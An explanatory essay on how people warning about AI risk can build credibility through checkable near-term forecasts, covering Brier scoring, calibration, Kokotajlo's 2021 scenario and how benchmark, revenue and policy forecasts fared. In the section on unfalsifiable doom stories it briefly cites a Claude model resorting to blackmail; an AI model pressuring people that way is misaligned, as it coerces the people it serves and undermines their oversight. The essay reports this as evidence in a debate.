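# Choosing which near-term AI forecasts to stake public credibility on

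## What it means to stake credibility on a forecast

Staking credibility on a forecast means publishing a claim about the near future under one's own name, making it specific enough for others to check, and accepting a loss of standing if it proves false. Weather services and election forecasters do this routinely. Some people who warn about dangers from advanced AI have adopted the practice deliberately, because their main warning, for example that AI systems may escape human control, could be confirmed only when it was too late to help. They therefore make smaller predictions that will come true or fail within months, as evidence of good judgement about the technology behind the danger. They hope to have a record that people can inspect before a crisis, when there will be little time to decide whom to believe.

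Argument alone seems to be a poor substitute for a record of past forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a tournament between specialists in threats to humanity and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about the long-run threat from AI. The two groups talked for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither materially changed the other's views. If informed people can't settle the matter in months of argument, a minister is unlikely to settle it in an afternoon, but a minister can at least read a list of past forecasts.

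Forecasts that people can check soon rarely address what they most want to know. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance, because questions about the survival of humanity may take decades to settle, while questions that settle fast have a debatable bearing on survival. One of their remedies is a cluster of early indicators, each closely correlated with the long-run outcome and only weakly with the others. Three indicators that all follow spending on computer chips would amount to one indicator counted three times. The paper's example is a scenario in which AI badly disrupts white-collar work by about 2040, for which experts in 2015 nominated three early warning signs. But the simplest clusters, they write, rest on informed observers' hunches about which indicators correlate with what. A person could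 be right about every AI benchmark for two years and still be wrong about extinction. A good record therefore gives people a reason to listen to the larger argument, but probably not to accept it.

### Making a claim that can fail

A near-term forecast is a claim about the future that events will prove right or wrong within about two years. Many confident claims about AI don't qualify because no event could show whether they are true. Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, complains that people make vague claims, such as that "AIs can never reason" or that AIs will be "as smart as PhDs", instead of specific ones, such as that an AI system will never beat a human at Go or that one will pass the PhD qualifying exam at Berkeley. The specific claims can turn out wrong, as the one about Go already has.

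Even the Berkeley exam forecast can't be scored until it specifies which department's exam counts, who marks it, and the date by which the system must pass. These details are its resolution criteria, the written rules that set what counts as yes or no, by what date, and who decides. Carlini's list of questions includes a rule of this kind, which allows an "AI system" to search the internet, run programs or use a calculator as long as it gets no human input. Without that rule, two people could watch the same system pass the same exam and disagree about which of them had been right.

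Eli Lifland is a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios and forecasts about advanced AI. In an interview for AXRP's episode *50* (2026), he said that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that detailed ones are worth making even when each is improbable, because they give other people something definite to dispute. Detailed claims also make it easier for critics to attack a forecast by picking out its strangest detail. Ten independent claims, each 80% likely, have only about an 11% chance of all coming true. A forecaster who combines them into a single story will therefore probably look wrong somewhere, whereas one who publishes them separately, each with its own probability, can expect about eight hits.

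### Scoring a record

A track record is all of a forecaster's settled forecasts, both hits and misses. If an advocate doesn't keep a full list, someone else may compile a partial one. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) argued that people should be wary of deferring to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer who has put the chance that misaligned AI kills everyone at close to 100%. Garfinkel cited a mixed history of predictions, including near-term extinction from nanotechnology and a claim that Yudkowsky's own team could build human-level AI before 2010. Garfinkel openly labeled the list cherry-picked, so it can't show how often Yudkowsky was right.

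A reader with a full list of forecasts should look partly at calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Events given 80%, for example, should happen about 80% of the time. Calibration is hard to judge from a short record. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten independent events 80% each, there is still about a one in eight chance that six or fewer will happen. An overconfident forecaster whose "80%" events really happen 60% of the time has about a one in six chance of seeing eight or more happen. Ten forecasts therefore provide some evidence of calibration, but not enough to reliably distinguish these two forecasters.

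The usual single number for accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the formula as

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

where N is the number of forecasts, f the probability and o the outcome. Lower is better. Suppose someone makes three forecasts, at 90%, 70% and 20%, and only the first event happens.

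| Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | happened (1) | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 70% | did not happen (0) | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| 20% | did not happen (0) | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.54, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of 0.18. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Nearly all of the 0.54 comes from the 70% forecast, because that event didn't happen. If it had, its squared gap would have been 0.09 and the overall score about 0.05. With only three forecasts, one outcome can change an excellent score into a middling one.

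The Brier score squares the error so that forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe. The *Scores FAQ* from the forecasting website Metaculus starts from a more obvious rule, under which a forecaster's score is the probability they gave to whatever happened, and higher is better. Under that rule, a forecaster who believes 80% scores 0.68 on average by stating 80% and 0.80 by stating 100%, so exaggerating improves the score. Under the Brier score, the same forecaster expects a penalty of 0.16 for stating 80% and 0.20 for stating 100%. The difference matters a good deal for advocates, who have other reasons to sound surer than they are.

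Real forecasting scores can look disappointing. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that records its staff's predictions, reported an organisation-wide Brier score of 0.217 over 743 settled forecasts, only somewhat better than the 0.250 it would have got by giving every question 50%. Its staff were reasonably well calibrated, except that they were overconfident when they claimed 90% or more. They had more room to improve at telling the events that would happen from the ones that wouldn't. This is a separate skill from calibration, since someone who gives heads a 50% chance on every coin toss is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which tosses will land heads. Scores also depend on the questions, because someone who forecasts only near-certainties will score better than someone who takes on hard cases. A Brier score is therefore weak evidence of skill without the list of questions behind it.

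### How much one outcome can prove

A forecaster can score very well and still give a critic no reason to change position. If both of them expected the event, its arrival favours neither. The measure that captures this is the likelihood ratio: how probable an outcome was on one view divided by how probable it was on a rival view. Say a warner gave some event 60% and a critic gave it 15%, and it happens:

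0.60 ÷ 0.15 = 4

A listener who first thought the two views equally likely should now think the warner's view four times as likely as the critic's. If both had given the event a 90% chance, the ratio would be 1, and the listener should still think the two views equally likely, however dramatic the event looked on the news.

Someone who warns about AI and expects a sudden catastrophe after years of ordinary progress may agree with critics about almost everything in the next two years. If so, even a long run of correct forecasts won't show whose view is better. Finding questions that would help takes work. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a method for finding them, in which experts on AI risk map out the events that would most inform a forecast of the long-run outcome.

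### The most likely year and the middle year

Forecasts about AI often take the form of a date, and "when do you expect it?" has at least two honest answers. The modal year is the single most likely year for an event. The median year is the year by which the event is 50% likely to have happened. Imagine a forecaster who spreads belief about some AI milestone like this:

| Year | Chance of arriving that year | Chance of having arrived by the end of it |
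|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% | 15% |
| 2028 | 22% | 37% |
| 2029 | 11% | 48% |
| 2030 | 10% | 58% |
| 2031 | 8% | 66% |
| Later, thinly spread over many years, or never | 34% | – |

The modal year is 2028. The median is 2030, because the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until then. The median is later than the mode because the distribution is skewed. The milestone could arrive much later than 2028 but not much sooner.

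A forecaster whose median is two years later than their modal year will seem to have pushed their forecast back two years if they give the modal year in one interview and the median in the next, even if their beliefs haven't changed. AI Futures Project described a similar case in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The group complained that *The Washington Post* had compared the old modal year from its scenario AI 2027 with its lead author's new median, but admitted that it had not reported its old medians very prominently. Anyone who publishes a date would do well to say whether it is a mode or a median, and to give the chance that the event comes much later.

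### Ways to stake credibility, and what they cost

The simplest way to stake credibility on a forecast is to publish a statement with a probability, resolution criteria and the date of publication. Carlini set up a ready-made version with about 30 questions on the future of AI. Readers give the probability of a yes for half of them, and a range they are 90% sure will contain the answer for the rest. Anyone who leaves an email address gets a yearly reminder of how their answers are holding up, through January 2030. The answers are anonymous by default, which is fine for learning but puts no reputation at stake.

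An update condition is an observation that a forecaster says in advance will change a stated belief by a stated amount. A researcher who gives AI catastrophe a 30% chance might write that they will lower that to 20% if AI tools are not making AI research at least 1.5 times as fast by the end of 2027. Readers can then see how the near-term event bears on the belief they care about, which they would have to work out for themselves from an ordinary forecast.

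The odds someone accepts in a public bet show how confident they are, which words can leave vague. Risking £300 to win £100 makes sense only if they think their chance of winning is above 75%. A bet also involves an opponent, who has good reason to look for loopholes in the resolution criteria before signing.

All of these can harm other people as well as the forecaster, in two ways. First, a miss can discredit others. Most listeners don't keep track of which advocate said what, and they may hold "they said this would happen by now" against researchers who never said it, or who argued against it at the time. The forecaster would have received most of the credit for a hit, and so is tempted to take more risk than colleagues would choose.

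The other drawback is that a public capability forecast can advertise AI companies. Such a forecast predicts what AI systems will be able to do, as opposed to what harm they will cause or how people will respond. Investors and rival companies can read it as well as regulators, and a claim that AI will soon do most office work is good publicity for a company that sells AI. In March 2025, Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, and many readers accused him of buying into the hype of AI company chiefs. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd scored those forecasts and found them too slow. That answers the charge of exaggeration, but an accurate forecast can still attract money to the technology it warns about. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock raise a related worry that some questions in risk tournaments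 may be as useful to people with bad intentions as to people with good ones. A partial solution is the sealed forecast, whose text stays secret while its author can later prove that it existed and when.

### Why the timing matters in late 2026

A forecasting record takes a long time to build. When Open Philanthropy counted its staff's forecasts, only 743 of the 2,850, about a quarter, had known outcomes.

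There may not be much time to build credibility through forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November revision by the group behind AI 2027, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive during 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would rather fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human team and no AI. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, a two-year forecast published now will settle after the period when its author most needed to be believed, and only questions that close within the next few months could still help.

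Tadepalli (2026) disputes the dates in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, arguing that people are updating too quickly. The November revision relies most on a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, about faster progress at the AI company Anthropic. Tadepalli objects that the report concerns the automation of AI research and gives no evidence on whether such automation leads to AI that outdoes experts in every field, which is the step that people with longer timelines usually dispute. This disagreement again shows the gap between rigour and relevance, here between two parties who both take rapid progress seriously. Events by the end of 2027 should favour one side or the other, provided that someone first writes usable resolution criteria, since outsiders cannot observe whether a company would rather fire its researchers.

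## Deciding whether to make near-term forecasts at all

A track record takes so long to build that an advocate has to start publishing forecasts before knowing whether anyone will look at them. But writing down concrete claims exposes the writer's mistakes, sometimes within days, and a good record can lead people to listen to someone few would otherwise have consulted. A 2021 blog post illustrates both benefits and some of their limits.

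### A forecast that won its author a hearing

In August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a history of the next five years of AI written as if they had already happened. He worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, at the time and now leads the AI Futures Project. He wrote the most plausible 2022 he could think of, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and so on. He meant to continue until the story reached "singularity/extinction/utopia" but published only as far as 2026.

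The story in *What 2026 looks like* starts with chatbots that are fun but erratic. By 2023 the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train and earn that back within a year or so. In 2024 companies stop building much bigger models, the US and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs, and the chip shortage eases as new factories open. In 2025 developers get better results by letting models run longer before answering, in "bureaucracies" of many cooperating parts, which people now call agent frameworks. AI assistants become useful for serious work in 2026, though world economic growth has not sped up. Meanwhile, political campaigns and governments use AI for propaganda and censorship so heavily that the internet splits into separate territories.

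*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) divided the years 2022 to 2024 into 35 predictions and marked each one.

| Year | Right | Ambiguous or partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 |

(The original gives 8 and 6 in the bottom row, which is an addition error.) The share of fully correct predictions fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as expected when each year's predictions build on guesses about the year before. These grades are rough, because the grader spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and included statements as vague as "the hype is building". Kokotajlo also gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or say whether 19 out of 35 was better than he should have expected.

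In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the post with Kokotajlo year by year. Kokotajlo was right about early revenue, models that run for longer, and AI agents that browse the web and use computers. But he expected the chip shortage to ease and it got worse, and he accepted that his propaganda prediction was basically wrong. He was right about agents partly for the wrong reason. He expected developers to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they mostly used maths, coding and web research problems. The grader also had the impression that the technical claims did better than those about society. A minister who wants to know how voters will react to AI should therefore give this record less weight than one who wants to know what AI will be able to do.

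Some of the errors became apparent almost immediately. The day after publishing, Kokotajlo learned that chatbots in China already had 10 million active users, and added this to the post. The AI researcher Katja Grace pointed out that he had probably exaggerated how many Americans would get their news from social media, since many older people rely on television, radio and print. Another mistake went unnoticed for years. He had imagined AI assistants that play video games with their users, and told Collier that some "napkin math" would have shown that this costs too much for the revenue it brings in. If he had written a vaguer essay about the coming of powerful AI, neither he nor his readers would have found these mistakes.

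The post also helped its author's career, though not entirely because it came true. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after it appeared, when few of its predictions had come due, so the company can't have hired him for a proven record. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recounts that the job limited what he could say in public, and that the promised sequel came out only after he had left. The post's record began to matter later. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten and volunteered on the sequel, AI 2027, wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then listed exceptions. Collier found parts of AI 2027 implausible but was uneasy about dismissing them, given how well the older post had done. When Collier asked how much weight readers should give that record, Kokotajlo answered "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He explained that AI 2027 covers fewer years but more technological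 changes, including AI that rapidly improves itself.

This is only one case, and people know about it because the post's predictions did well. Few people whose 2021 scenarios failed are interviewed about them five years later.

### The case for not giving dates

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives an extreme warning but no date for the disaster. They think some things about the future are easy to predict and others are hard, and that the date is one of the hard ones. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the book's website, uses the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who foresaw nuclear chain reactions but could not have told the US government in 1939 that a bomb would be ready to test in six years. As evidence that predicted dates for AI have been unstable, the page reports that Metaculus forecasters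 expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049 when asked in 2021, but in 2033 when asked in 2023. An advocate who had adopted their figure would have had to move it 16 years earlier within two years. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments have to act without knowing the date, because they may not learn it in time.

The two authors also avoid committing to a particular path. In *Resources for Part II*, they write that the extinction story in their book "isn't a prediction", and that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it if many paths lead there. Suppose companies could develop superhuman AI in five equally likely ways, each with a 90% chance of ending in disaster. The overall chance of disaster is then 90%, but the chance that companies take any given path is only 20%. An advocate who published one path as a forecast would probably be wrong, and listeners might then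 dismiss the warning of disaster too.

The arithmetic is right, but it takes the 90% as given. People can be sure that an ice cube in hot tea will melt because they have seen ice melt, but nobody has seen superhuman AI. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligent AI but no testable ones about earlier systems. They founded the AI company Mechanize and so have a stake in the dispute, but their objection is fair. Yudkowsky and Soares cite cases of AI misbehaviour, such as a Claude model resorting to blackmail, as evidence that AIs develop alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail is a very human thing to do. Without forecasts made before these events, it is hard to tell which theory gave them a higher probability.

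Someone who knows that the ice will melt can also predict that it will be smaller in a minute. So an advocate can use the argument about end points to decline to give a date or a path, but not to decline to make near-term forecasts altogether. In his own warning, a letter that Albert Einstein signed, Szilard gave no date for a bomb but did say that a nuclear chain reaction was almost certainly achievable in the immediate future. Kokotajlo's post suggests that even the timing of new AI abilities is sometimes predictable a few years ahead, although he told Collier that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years".

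### Whether short-range skill carries over

Another reason to abstain is that even an excellent two-year record may be weak evidence of long-range accuracy. Nuño Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023), suspects that short-range forecasters pick up habits that mislead them over longer periods. "Things will change more slowly than you think" is good advice for forecasting next month, but may be bad advice for the next 20 years. Sempere is a forecaster in the group Samotsvety, which is relatively bullish about AI transforming the world. The superforecasters in the tournament on existential risk were more sceptical. Both groups include people who are good at short-range questions, so listeners can't decide whose long-range view to accept from short-range records alone.

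Forecasters who predict no change can also look better than they are. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance of a pandemic each year. A forecaster who says 2% every year is exactly right, but one who says 0% will have a better Brier score until a pandemic happens, and there is an 82% chance of none in the first ten years. If the first pandemic comes in year 50, the 0% forecaster will have had the better score for 49 years, and the accurate forecaster's score will then be only slightly better, at 0.0196 compared with 0.0200.

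This problem is worse for forecasts of catastrophe than for forecasts of what AI can do. AI has improved so quickly in 2026 that people who predict no change in its abilities are often wrong within months. But people who predict no AI catastrophe next year will probably be right every time they are scored, even if the danger is real, because a catastrophe could leave nobody to score them. An alarming forecast can also lead people to reduce the risk, and if they prevent the disaster, the forecast looks wrong. Sempere points out that one could instead forecast what would happen if nobody took precautions, but then nobody could tell whether the forecast was right.

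Despite his objections, Sempere doesn't recommend giving up on forecasting. He thinks it does "OK" compared with other ways of thinking about the future of AI, such as books, think-tank reports and deference to prominent intellectuals. He would like forecasters to answer questions that bear on specific decisions, instead of ones like how many papers on language processing will appear by 2030. His objections mainly give advocates a reason not to overstate what a good forecasting score shows.

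### What happens to people who don't forecast

Abstaining works only if other people accept that the abstainer has made no forecast, and often they don't. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), Yudkowsky criticised Open Philanthropy for having relied on timelines that were too long. One of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, had estimated in 2020 a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2050. A commenter replied that it wasn't obvious Yudkowsky had done any better, and cited two of his past statements. In 2017 he had made an even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by January 1, 2030. In December 2022 he had tweeted that parents conceiving then "may have a fair chance" of seeing their child reach kindergarten. The commenter calculated that such a child would start kindergarten in September 2028, took "a fair chance" to mean 50%, and inferred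 that Yudkowsky's median for human extinction was late 2028.

Yudkowsky answered that saying "I don't know" is better than "saying a bunch of wrong stuff". Given the bet and the tweet, the commenter didn't accept that this was all he had said. Neither of them is being unreasonable. Yudkowsky wrote the tweet to dampen excitement about ChatGPT, and said in it that he could be wrong and that human-level AI would take "surprisingly long" to arrive. If "a fair chance" meant 70%, the implied median would be later than 2028. But he didn't say what number he meant, and a critic supplied one. Someone who wants to abstain has to do so consistently, by saying plainly that they have no date to offer and by not joking about the end of the world or betting on it.

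In the same discussion, Yudkowsky said that AI 2027 had sacrificed future credibility by putting a year in its title. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the exchange took place, disagreed. He argued that people who believe powerful AI is very close should say so loudly, so that others treat the problem as urgent and so that they themselves "can stand corrected when it doesn't happen". The second reason seems stronger. When a clear forecast fails, everyone, including its author, can see that something in the underlying view needs to change, whereas people can argue indefinitely about what an old tweet meant.

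### Who should forecast

Individual researchers usually have good reason to forecast. They can change their minds in public without consulting a board, and their early mistakes are unlikely to attract much attention. Abstaining makes sense for researchers whose employers restrict what they can say, as OpenAI did with Kokotajlo. It also makes sense for researchers who expect much the same from the next two years as their critics do. They would do better to say openly that they agree than to make forecasts both sides expect to come true.

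For a campaign group, the choice depends on what it is asking for. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wants major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It could make the same demand whether the danger were two years away or ten, so a date would give opponents something to refute without adding much to the argument. A few forecasts about how AI systems will behave before the danger arrives would still help to answer the charge that MIRI's theory is untestable. But a group that wants a law passed this year because of what it expects AI to do next year is already relying on a forecast, and should publish it with a probability.

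Evaluators such as METR are in a more awkward position because other people use their measurements to settle forecasts. If an evaluator stakes its reputation on a model passing some test, people may suspect it of choosing a test it expected the model to pass. It can reasonably forecast things that someone else will measure. For its own tests, it can publish the expected result and the scoring rules before the work begins, which also makes a surprise harder to explain away.

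A body that must stay neutral, such as a parliamentary research service, should generally not make its own forecasts. Legislators on all sides need to trust it, and a forecast about AI can look like taking sides even when it is accurate. It can collect other people's forecasts, ask the forecasters to agree on resolution criteria, and publish their scores. Its staff should be careful about offhand remarks, because journalists will attribute a director's guess at a conference to the whole institution. If the law requires the body to advise on future risks, it has to do some forecasting, and publishing a range of estimates from named outside forecasters is safer than using vague wording that each party can read as it likes.

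## Checking how well each kind of AI forecast has done

Before giving a claim an 80% probability, a forecaster should check its base rate, meaning how often earlier forecasts of that kind came true. For AI, base rates differ a lot by subject. Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated AI's performance on tests and in mathematics, as well as AI companies' revenue. They have more often overestimated how much people such as employers, dealmakers and voters would respond to it.

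Much of the evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament mentioned earlier. Since the summer of 2025 it has also run a panel called LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains that LEAP conducts monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and other experts, as well as superforecasters and members of the public.

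### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems used to compare AI models. The 169 superforecasters and subject experts in the 2022 tournament forecast results on several benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
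| Score reached on MATH (competition maths) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but perhaps more from enthusiasm than from insight. People who know a technology well may tend to expect a lot of it, which would make their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for technologies that progress slowly. On green technology, where progress was disappointing, the experts' forecasts were further off than the superforecasters'. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters expected $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. Across all 38 questions that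 had settled, the two groups were about equally accurate.

A later survey was much more accurate. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) collected forecasts from 421 people between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. The research group Epoch AI helped grade them a year later, and its *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts with the results.

| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
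|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths with checkable answers) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks that use percentages, the median forecast was off by about 10 points on average and 20 at worst. The FrontierMath forecast was almost exact, but the survey's timing helped. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, raising the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, that score already beat the median forecast of people who had answered before the announcement, with a whole year of the forecast period left.

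The respondents were mostly readers of AI Digest, and half of them expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those who gave later dates forecast the benchmarks slightly more accurately, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Similarly, in the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the settled questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks.

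A well-informed individual's forecast can miss by far more than a crowd's median. Benjamin Todd joined LEAP in August 2025 and forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026. In the October 2026 review described earlier, Todd reports that the best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI's grading confirms the 40% figure. The 94% figure is consistent with *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), which follows scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier and concludes that AI can now solve about 90% of well-defined research problems. Todd was still more bullish than most of the panel, but he could have done better by copying the AI Digest median, which was already public and forecast 40% for the end of 2025.

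He also forecast a score of 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, for the end of 2026, but the best score was already 53% by the end of 2025.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete at a set success rate. Todd writes that most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and that AI reached that level in April.

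The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3 hours for the public, 3.4 for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. The survey ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and the published record was 1.5 hours when it opened. On May 8, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which was above the public's median and just below the other two. Most of the rise that the forecasters expected over about eight months had therefore happened before the survey closed.

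The same panel forecast when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from the record of 3 hours and 6 minutes, and the record had just doubled in a single step. The experts' date therefore looks late, and the public's very late.

### Mathematics

The largest misses were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at top conferences estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Todd puts their median answer at about 2054. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, on September 8, 2026, about 28 years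 earlier than the median estimate.

Other forecasters were closer, but still expected it too late. The panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 and a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030. (That question also requires the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof.) Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027, for a Brier score of 0.86, where 1 is the worst possible. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to get it right, with a July 2025 forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

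By the spring of 2026, the direction of AI progress was easier to see. In May, after AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry, a mathematician contributing to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) bet that progress would not level off soon and expected AI to solve many more problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than they had looked. This forecast came true in about four months, and making it didn't require naming a specific problem.

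Predicting which problem AI will solve is much harder. *Calabi-Yau at 50* reports on 49 open problems in a FrontierMath collection, which mathematicians had rated for importance in advance. By autumn 2026, AI had solved five alone and another five with people, about 20% in all. The ratings did little to predict which ones. AI solved or helped to solve eight of the 40 problems in the two lower classes and two of the nine in the two higher ones, nearly the same share. These are too few cases to show that importance makes no difference, but they give a forecaster little reason to be confident that AI will solve a minor problem before a major one.

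For a named problem chosen in advance, 20% is a better starting point than the much higher success rate in recent papers, because mathematicians tend to write papers about the problems on which AI made progress. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) counted 717 named open problems in papers that made substantive use of AI. Of these, 103 remained open and 93 were only partly resolved, so at most 521 (73%) were fully resolved.

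### Company revenue

Revenue forecasts were too low even among people who expected rapid progress. The median respondent to the AI Digest survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. (Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12.)

Part of the error came from the survey's outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also assumed that revenue would grow two- or threefold, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Even from the correct base, a threefold rise would have given only $19.2 billion.

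Revenue forecasts were too low again in 2026. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by the end of the year, and that the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even AI 2027 forecast only $38 billion for the leading company in September, when Anthropic was at around $65 billion. Todd's own median forecast for all the frontier companies at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he now thinks may be too high. Forecasters who have been too low two years running therefore can't correct the error by doubling every number.

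### Adoption, jobs and policy

Forecasts about the wider economy have been less dramatic and, on the whole, more accurate. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and it assisted with 5.7%. Most forecasters also expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd judges that they were right. This earns them little credit, though, because sceptics of AI expected the same.

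Bold claims about particular jobs have a worse record. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform radiologists within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks this as a miss, citing a 17.3% rise in the number of US radiologists, from 30,723 to 36,024. Hinton's claim combined a forecast about what AI could do with one about whether hospitals would still need radiologists, and the ledger graded the second.

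Public opinion also moved more slowly than AI forecasters expected. The AI Digest respondents predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but only about 0.6% did. This gives advocates some reason to doubt that voters will become alarmed as soon as AI becomes impressive.

Forecasting what an institution will announce is harder still. AI Digest also asked whether OpenAI would raise its published risk ratings for its models in four areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. All three ratings rose, so these forecasts had a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, so that question could not be scored.

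The longest record of forecasts about governments and investors comes from the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that makes about ten predictions and grades them a year later. Since 2018, it has graded 33 predictions (48%) as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses. Its breakdown by topic covers predictions made up to 2024 and gives half credit for partial hits.

| Topic | Predictions | Score |
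|---|---|---|
| Industry (products, adoption, company behaviour) | 10 | 75% |
| Policy | 6 | 67% |
| Research | 16 | 63% |
| Hardware | 8 | 44% |
| Geopolitics | 4 | 38% |
| Investment | 4 | 38% |

The lower rows contain so few predictions that investment would have scored 63%, the same as research, if one of its two misses had been a hit. The predictions also came without probabilities, so their calibration can't be measured. Still, the results suggest that predictions of a specific political or financial event within a year come true only about half the time, even when the forecasters follow AI for a living and choose which events to predict.

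### Why most errors were on the slow side

According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. He gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also treated a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% as comparable to one from 10% to 12%, when the equivalent rise is from 10% to 20%.

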